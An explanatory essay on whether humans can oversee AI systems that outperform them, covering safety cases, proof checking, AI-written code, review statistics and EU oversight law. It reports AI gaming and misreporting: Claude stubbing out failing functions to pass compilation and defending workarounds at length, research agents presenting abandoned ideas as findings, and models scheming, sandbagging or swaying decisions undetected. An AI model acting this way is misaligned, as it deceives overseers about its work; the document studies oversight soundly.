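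A high volume of requests can also lead to what Mitchell and colleagues describe as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. If developers then use these approvals to train the system, it may learn to produce confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which would make careless approval more likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and report no experiment that measures it.

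Even a low failure rate adds up when oversight has to succeed many times. Engels and colleagues consider a case in which a single failure means permanent loss of control. By their formula, a 1% chance of failure per round reduces the chance of still being in control to half after about 69 rounds.

### A safety case that took oversight for granted

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In one, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It argued partly that a scheming model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human, because ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company.

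Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues concluded in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that DeepMind had asserted this premise without demonstrating it. The safety case cited "threat modelling and examples" but provided neither. It also didn't specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut the model down.

The review also gives examples of severe harm that required no stealth. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the company over $460 million. These examples undermine the claim that human oversight reliably prevents severe harm, though they don't show that it is generally ineffective. An AI system may also be harder to oversee than an employee, since it can work faster, produce more than people can read and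 repeat the same mistake across many copies. DeepMind had acknowledged some of these problems. In one of its tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected.

Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, as reviewers in other safety-critical industries do. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. They also say that the document's gaps reflect the state of the field as well as DeepMind's own work.

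### Judging the arrangement instead of each output

One response is to have people judge the limits, tests and other controls on the system instead of each output. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. Instead of approving every payment, a manager could cap spending at £5,000 a day, allow payments only to accounts on an approved list and have separate software match each invoice to an order. She can check the cap without knowing whether any particular payment is wise, by trying to pay £5,001 and seeing whether the bank refuses.

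Mitchell and colleagues recommend several parts of such an arrangement, including limits on what an agent may do without approval, automatic checks, planted errors, and audits that compare an agent's account of its work with the record of what it did. They intend these measures to support human reviewers, not replace them, but note that planted errors and audits can still work when a reviewer's judgment in the moment has declined.

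Barrett and colleagues add that the people judging the arrangement should examine the organisation as well as the test results, asking, for example, whether it tests each new version, whether anyone independent has checked the tests, and who can stop a release despite commercial pressure. Aviation and nuclear power already require evidence of this kind.

Their own review suggests that people can do some of this without matching the system's abilities. Six people, working about one day a week for three months, found that 9 of DeepMind's 11 tests of situational awareness (roughly, what a model understands about its own circumstances) depended on essentially the same skill. In each, the model had to realise that it could finish the task only by changing a configuration file. The reviewers did not need to outperform Gemini at anything to notice this overlap. But the review is not evidence that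 such a team would spot a real danger, because nobody knows whether there was one to find.

Tests also provide weak evidence about rare failures. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, an organisation needs about 3,000 representative trials without a failure. Barrett and colleagues say that systems capable of severe harm typically have to meet a standard closer to one failure in a billion, which would take about three billion failure-free trials to demonstrate. A system that recognises a test might also perform badly to hide an ability.

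Using other AI systems as monitors helps only if they make different errors. If three monitors each miss 10% of a system's errors independently, all three will miss only one in 1,000. If they all miss the same errors, the second and third monitors add nothing. People tend to share fewer errors with a machine than other machines do, so a few human checks may catch errors that several more AI monitors would miss. Barrett and colleagues also warn that if AI helps write the monitors and tests that later oversee AI, the oversight is no longer independent.

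Limits don't depend on anyone recognising an error, but they only restrict harms that somebody anticipated. The payment agent could still waste £5,000 every day on unnecessary orders from approved suppliers, and the cap would block a legitimate bill for £6,000. Limits are even harder to set when the harm comes from what an answer says. A hospital can stop a program from prescribing more than the maximum dose, but no similar limit would stop it from giving a patient the wrong diagnosis.

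## Machine-written proofs and code: checking what the reviewer could not have produced

A spending cap limits the damage a system can do but does not show whether the system's answers are right. In mathematics and software, a machine can sometimes check the answers. A reviewer can then approve work that she could not have produced, and perhaps could not follow, without trusting whoever produced it.

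### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model and covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The published results include a claimed step towards the Riemann hypothesis and a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science.

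Producing the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Experts typically take months or years to review a major result before mathematicians accept it. OpenAI had already acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that it is hard to establish whether a research-level proof is correct without expert review.

Many of the manuscripts therefore come with a second version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have one.

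### What a proof checker guarantees

Suppose someone proves that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing the numbers as 2k and 2m. Their sum is 2k + 2m, which equals 2(k + m), so it is even. In Lean, she must justify each step with a definition or a rule of logic, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that the step follows. If she writes 2(k − m) by mistake, the kernel rejects the proof. It applies the same rules to a proof with a million steps, whether a professor or a language model wrote it.

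If the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions, unless the kernel itself has a fault. A rejected proof does not yet establish the theorem, which may still be true. The checker catches almost every faulty step and never turns a right answer into a wrong one, and no reviewer in the earlier sections came close to that. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues propose formal proofs for this reason, as a remedy for the unreliability of language models in mathematics.

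The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the Lean file contains "odd numbers" instead of "primes". The proof is then trivial, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean will accept the proof, although it has nothing to do with primes.

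Someone who could never prove the conjecture can still spot this mistake if she knows what a prime is. But the statement of a research result may depend on dozens of definitions that only specialists understand. Lean's conventions can also mislead a newcomer. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in the natural numbers. A reviewer who uses the checker therefore needs to understand only the statement, not the proof, but in some fields few people can do even that.

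A person must also check the assumptions, because software cannot determine whether they are reasonable. A theorem about every number that is both even and odd is true whatever its conclusion, because no such number exists. An author can also assume the hard part of a proof, or leave a gap and mark it with the word "sorry". Software can count these gaps and list the axioms, or basic assumptions, that a proof uses. When OpenAI released ten earlier results in August, Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no "sorry".

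Finally, somebody has to judge whether the result is new and whether it matters. A proof can pass every check in Lean and still repeat a known result or use other people's ideas without properly citing them. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found existing solutions that the keeper of a list of these problems had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Experts also told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results from August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

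This judgment may be harder for the October manuscripts. Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the model both chose a question and wrote its formal statement, no person had an intended meaning to compare the statement with.

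### How mathematicians have received the work

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publishing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

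A proof checker rejects mistakes such as sign errors. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are only about 2% of the total, but that figure reflects the problems people found in a day, and other manuscripts may have undiscovered problems.

OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and warns that results without a formal proof may contain errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of them to prove correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that may be serious. He is mainly worried about the results that have no Lean proof, which are more than half. These still need an expert to read them, and the experts have found that difficult:

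- Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal check.
- Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.
- Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of summaries, which runs to about 40 pages, overwhelming.

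Others were enthusiastic. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had produced the claimed Riemann result would instantly win a Fields Medal, as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports.

In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee writes that she asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released, about one of the company's high-profile results. It called the result "a serious hallucination". Without a formal proof or an expert audit, she had no good way to tell whether to trust the model or the system that produced the result.

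Even a correct and formally checked proof may not help mathematicians much if nobody can understand it. Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper claiming to solve one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Lean can establish that a theorem is true without showing why, and mathematicians often want the explanation so they can solve other problems.

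### Moving Bun to another language

Most software has no formal proof, but programmers can run it and test what it does. Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, has more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes moving its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude did the work over 11 days while Sumner supervised. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

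Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he mostly used a model the company had not yet released. But the new version is in use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found a Bun version number newer than the latest official release.

The change added about a million lines of code. At ten seconds a line, reading them all would take one person almost 2,800 hours. Sumner relied on several other checks:

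- Bun already had more than 60,000 tests, which made up to 1.4 million individual checks. They were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so he could run the same tests on the old and new versions. He merged the new code only when it passed all of them on every platform, and he confirmed that none had been skipped.
- Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a working program, refuses code with certain memory errors. This protection does not fully cover sections marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of the new code.
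- At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and their instructions were to find what was wrong.
- Sumner read much of the new code beside the old, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two.

The old program also settled what the new one should do, so nobody had to decide afresh what counted as correct behaviour.

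The checks were not enough on their own. When Sumner asked Claude to get the code to compile, it replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, which the compiler accepted. He also noticed suspiciously long comments justifying workarounds, and told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. This is a good example of anomaly spotting, since a reviewer can recognize a long excuse as a warning sign without having worked out what the code should be.

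The tests also missed some errors. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the move introduced, all since fixed. In one, Claude had copied an instruction into a kind of check that Rust leaves out of finished programs, so the feature that depended on it worked in the developers' test version but broke in the version for users. In another, a temporary value left in the code cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. Unlike a formal proof, which covers every case in its statement, a test covers only the cases that somebody thought to try.

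Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, so he was not fully outclassed as a reviewer. He was much slower than the system, but he understood the work well enough to recognise a bad workaround. His account is better evidence that tests can replace reading the code than that they can replace knowledge of the program.

### What a flat revert rate shows

Few companies have a million existing checks for each change they make. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The study covers 196,212 *pull requests* (proposed code changes) from 802 developers. By April 2026, an active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many as before the goal. The researchers' main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, at about 1.46 times.

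The number of people reviewing code did not keep up, and each of them had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

But the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

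It is tempting to conclude that the lost human review had been worth little. Suppose that developers used to make 50 faulty changes a month. Reviewers caught 20, and of the 30 that got through, the company later noticed and reverted 10. Now suppose the reviewers catch none. The company will still revert about 10 a month if any of the following is true:

- AI helps developers make only 30 faulty changes instead of 50.
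- Automated reviewers catch the 20 that people used to catch.
- The 20 extra faults are ones that nobody notices for a year, such as a rare security hole or code that is hard to modify.

Only the first two would be good news, but the revert rate is the same in all three. A flat rate is evidence against a sudden rise in obvious faults that appear quickly, but it does not show how many errors the reviewers caught before or after the change. He and colleagues say their measures do not capture defects, incidents or maintenance problems, and that reverts can look rarer because the total number of changes has grown. They recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer check.

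Other projects show a similar decline in scrutiny, though less clearly. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without any explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in code for AI research, the human review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use than for others. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may partly reflect who uses AI most heavily.

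### Research that ran correctly and failed

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which people were clearly still better judges than the system. The researchers gave the central questions of two unpublished AI papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

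They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had supplied code to reproduce every result. But they dropped promising ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, then presented these failures as findings. One agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal workings to detect unfamiliar data and concluded that none could help. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". No test would have caught the error, because each experiment had run correctly and the mistake was in the agent's inference.

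AI reviewers did notice many of the same faults. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended accepting either paper. But it listed the most serious problems alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The rejections also don't show that the tool could recognise good work, since it never had any to assess.

The study is small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Their advantage came from months of work on the same question, and they may have preferred their own approach to it. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

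### With and without a mechanical check

The difference between these cases is how much of the work a machine can check.

| Work | What a machine can check | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step | The statement, the assumptions and the importance of the result |
| Moving a program to another language | Behaviour that the tests cover | Behaviour that no test covers |
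| New software feature | Whether it passes the tests written for it | Whether those tests ask for the right thing |
| Open-ended research | Whether the code runs and the results repeat | Whether the experiments answer the question |
| Bail decision | Whether the record is complete | Almost everything else |

A mechanical check can replace a reviewer's competence only where someone can specify in advance exactly what conditions a correct answer must satisfy. That person still needs to be competent, but can work without time pressure and write one standard for thousands of outputs. The standard should not come from the system being checked, since a model that writes both a program and its tests can make the same mistake in both. Bun's tests, for example, existed before the move to Rust began.

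Many tasks are harder for a machine to check than a proof but easier than a bail decision, and an organisation can often separate the part a machine can check. If a program draws up a hospital's staff rota, software can confirm that every ward has enough nurses and that nobody works two shifts in a row. The ward manager, who could not have produced a valid rota for 300 people herself, then only has to judge whether the rota is fair.

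## Laws that require a competent overseer

Some laws require a person to stay involved, however well a machine does the work. The European Union's AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or assists judges. It divides the duties between *providers*, who develop a system, and *deployers*, the organisations that use it.

### What the AI Act requires

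The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output
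- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Nothing on this list requires the overseer to judge cases as well as the system does. The first item is close to spotting anomalies. For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each output, so approval is only one way to comply.

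The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising people in a crowd from camera images. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Suppose a system produces 1,000 matches, 10 of them wrong, and each reviewer rejects half of the wrong matches and 10% of the right ones. One reviewer would stop 5 wrong matches and 99 right ones. Two independent reviewers would stop 7 or 8 wrong matches and 188 right ones.

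That tradeoff may be worthwhile if a wrong match leads to an arrest and a missed match only means someone has to show a passport. The second reviewer will help less if both reviewers tend to confuse the same lookalikes. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can be especially harmful.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out separate duties for deployers. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. A deployer with reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Article 26 doesn't specify how competent an overseer must be, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

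### When the duties begin

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and lending. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

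Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment also weakened a separate duty on staff training. Organisations must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

Guidance on oversight is still limited. The amended Act calls for Commission guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, among others. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk and leave the requirements to later documents. The draft guidelines are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) mentions an international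 guideline on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, which was then still in development.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the draft guidelines as stating that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". A company therefore can't escape the Act's requirements by having a person approve the output.

### Human involvement under data protection law

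Adding a human reviewer to an automated decision can change how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

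The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a reviewer who changes nothing. To prevent this, European data protection regulators stated in 2018 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, which requires a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

In its 2023 Schufa judgment, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. This can be so even when an employee of the lender formally makes the final decision.

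If a score is more accurate than a reviewer, and she has little information that it doesn't include, she will usually make better decisions by following it. But the more consistently she follows it, the more her decisions look automated. If she overrode the score at random, she would look more independent but do more harm.

### Oversight that improves decisions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions and is not merely a formality. This is nearly the same as substantive review. The EDPS states that it is not interpreting the law, so an organisation whose oversight does not meet this definition has not necessarily broken the AI Act or the GDPR.

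Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly concerns what overseers are able to do. A pharmacist might understand a dosing program's limits, know the risk of relying on it too much, read its output correctly and have a working override button. She would seem to have all the abilities Article 14 lists, even if most of her overrides replaced good doses with bad ones. A court could still decide that the program was not "effectively overseen", as Article 14 also requires, but that interpretation is not settled.

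If quality means accuracy, an outclassed reviewer can pass the EDPS's test only if she meets the break-even condition. She has a better chance if quality also depends on how severe the mistakes are. The EDPS separately defines *effective* oversight as having a positive impact on outcomes, which includes preventing harm, promoting fairness and improving accountability. A pharmacist who delays some safe medicines but stops a few lethal doses could meet that definition.

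An organisation can't assume that a reviewer who is less accurate than the system will at least be fairer. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some of them with recommendations from an AI system. One system was designed to reduce bias and another was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

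Organisations also need to check whether a reviewer passes the test. The EDPS recommends that auditors examine how far reviewers depend on a system, and gives the example of VioGén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS acknowledges that this may show trust in the tool, but questions whether the officers were using their own judgment.

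The officers' 95% agreement rate alone doesn't show whether they reviewed the recommendations competently. If a program made the right recommendation in 99% of cases, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 99% of the time. An auditor needs to know which 5% of recommendations the officers rejected and whether they were right to do so. Judges who override risk scores rarely find out whether they were right, and police officers may not either. It would be better to test the officers on planted errors and old cases with known outcomes.

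### Competence when nobody matches the system

"Competence" in Article 26 could mean skill at making the decision that the system now makes. The EDPS leans towards this reading for specialised work, suggesting that effective oversight may require expertise in radiology for software that reads scans, or in finance for software that scores mortgage applicants. But an expert can still be less accurate than the system, as most of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment were. If competence meant matching the system, no available person could lawfully oversee the most accurate systems, which lawmakers probably did not intend.

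Competence could also be read as skill at overseeing a particular system, which a specialist in AI failures might have without being an expert in the field where the system is used. This reading fits Article 14's emphasis on limitations and anomalies, and an employer could test the skill by measuring how often the overseer catches the system's errors and how often they override correct outputs. The EDPS recommends training reviewers on examples of the system's failures, since research has found that seeing failures during training can reduce over-reliance.

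The AI Act addresses over-reliance partly by requiring providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address the design and context that cause the problem. A reviewer with 15 seconds per case may know about over-reliance but have no time to do anything except rely on the system. The forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* adds that people trust accurate systems more, so they are less likely to notice when those systems fail. If so, more capable systems would be harder to supervise. The post claims that Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses such problems. The current text does acknowledge over-reliance but does not say what to do if awareness is not enough.

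Working conditions can also keep a competent reviewer from using her skill. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they had too much work, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The advisers met job seekers in person and might have learned things the algorithm didn't take into account, but they had little chance to act on them.

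### Whether to keep the person, and for what

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* is the best-known criticism of such laws. He examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things the evidence suggests they can't do, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. He argues that these policies do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. Officials can answer objections by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

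Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would review the justification before the agency could go ahead. The EDPS describes a similar proposal by Johann Laux, under which organisations would justify each system in a detailed report and publish the results of tests on their human overseers. An agency whose reviewer is less competent than the system might fail such a test, and would then have to change her task or stop presenting her as a safeguard.

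In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) ask when a person should leave a decision to the system. They worry most about systems that are reliable enough to make people complacent but not reliable enough to run alone. They argue that, with some exceptions, organisations should not use algorithms for high-stakes decisions unless the algorithms are significantly better than people at all or part of the task. A person can then leave that part to the system and concentrate on the parts where people are still better. At a passport gate, for example, software could compare faces while an officer questions travellers whose documents look suspicious.

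This avoids asking the officer to recheck faces that the software compares better than she does. But the parts of a decision may not be independent. The officer may become suspicious partly because the software rejected a face, or relax because it accepted one. The EDPS quotes a warning by Crootof, Kaminski and Price that combining people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds", where people slow the software down and its inflexibility prevents them from using their judgment.

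Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles a person can fill, and they want lawmakers to state which ones they intend, since different roles need different skills. The table applies this idea to a reviewer who is less competent than the system.

| Role | What she needs | Whether being outclassed matters |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting outputs | To find more errors, or worse ones, than she introduces | Yes, often decisively |
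| Taking over when the system fails | To do the job tolerably without it | Only if her work is worse than stopping |
| Explaining a decision to the person affected | To understand the reasons and communicate them | Somewhat, if she can't follow the reasons |
| Slowing the process down | Time and the power to delay | Hardly |
| Answering for the decision | Authority over how the organisation uses the system | Less than her authority does |

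A law that requires only "a human in the loop" lets an organisation hire someone for one role and claim that they fill another. A hospital might employ someone to explain decisions kindly to patients, then tell regulators that she catches the software's mistakes. The roles can also conflict, because a delay that protects someone claiming benefits could kill a patient who needs an ambulance.

### Keeping someone to answer for the decision

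People who would keep a human reviewer for accountability can accept much of this criticism. As Corrêa and colleagues set out the argument, legal liability compensates victims and deters carelessness. An AI system has no legal personality, and it can't pay compensation or be deterred. If a doctor confirms a diagnosis from software and the diagnosis harms the patient, there is a person to hold responsible.

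But a victim could also sue the hospital or the developer, which have legal personality and usually more money than the reviewer. Deterrence works on a reviewer only if she could have prevented the mistake by taking more care. If she had no way of knowing that an output was wrong, punishing her for approving it would mostly teach her to override the system more often. If the system is more accurate than she is, those extra overrides could harm more people than they protect.

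The EDPS warns against using reviewers as scapegoats, and its account of Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why. Between 2016 and 2019, a program compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. They could have overridden the program without having to outperform it at anything difficult. The managers who set the targets had far more control over the outcome than any individual staff member.

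Accountability is a stronger reason to keep human reviewers when people can challenge a decision and have it changed. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns that he has an undiagnosed condition or has to look after his siblings. They use the example to argue for empathy, but the conversation also gives the teacher private information. A reviewer who hears appeals may improve on a system that is more accurate than she is, because the people who appeal give her information the system didn't have. She also sees only disputed cases, though people who don't know their rights may never appeal.

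Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act only partly delivers accountability. They criticise how it divides oversight duties between providers and deployers, and note that it lacks provisions on oversight by the organisation as a whole and how long oversight should last.

### Rules that put the machine first

An aviation rule already requires people to follow a machine's instructions over another person's. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft. If two airliners are about to collide, their systems coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

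On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane approached each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the passenger jet to descend. Seconds later, the jet's automated collision avoidance system (TCAS) told its pilots to climb, while the TCAS on the cargo plane told its pilots to descend. The passenger jet's crew followed the controller, so both planes descended and collided, killing 71 people. Two Japanese airliners had narrowly avoided a similar collision in January 2001.

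The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, then made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The evidence included years of engineering tests and simulations before airliners had to carry TCAS, and later the accidents themselves. TCAS only has to be better than the controller in the last seconds before a collision, when its information is more current and the other aircraft's safety depends on both crews obeying. No trial showed that it makes better decisions than controllers in general.

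The pilots still have a limited right to refuse a manoeuvre. They only have to recognise that it is dangerous, for instance because the aircraft is about to stall, and don't have to work out a better one.

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first system allowed to screen for diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in a year. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, it gives no result.

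The evidence came from a trial at ten primary care sites that enrolled 900 people with diabetes. The targets, set in advance, were a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%. The system reached about 87% and 91% when measured against a specialist reading centre that used more detailed images. The trial did not compare the system directly with eye doctors, so it showed that the system was good enough for this use but not that it was better than a specialist.

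The system's narrow use makes this standard easier to accept. A false alarm leads to an appointment with a specialist, who can examine the patient with better equipment. Many people with diabetes would otherwise miss their screening. The developer also accepted liability for the system's errors, so patients can hold someone responsible even though no doctor signs each result.

Utah went further in January 2026 by letting a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions and excludes drugs with a high risk of abuse. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system may act alone, and the company has malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

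The published evidence was weaker than for eye screening. Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans agreed with doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. This figure does not show who was right when they differed, and urgent care differs from renewing a prescription. The 250 supervised renewals are closer to the real task, but they would probably not reveal a rare danger. If one renewal in 1,000 were seriously wrong, there would be about a 78% chance that the first 250 included no serious errors.

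It is unclear how the AI Act would treat similar eye-screening systems in Europe. Article 14 does not require a doctor to approve every result, so a provider could argue that trained staff need only monitor the results and be able to stop the system. Article 22 of the GDPR might still require a legal basis for letting the system decide alone and a way for patients to ask a person to review the result.
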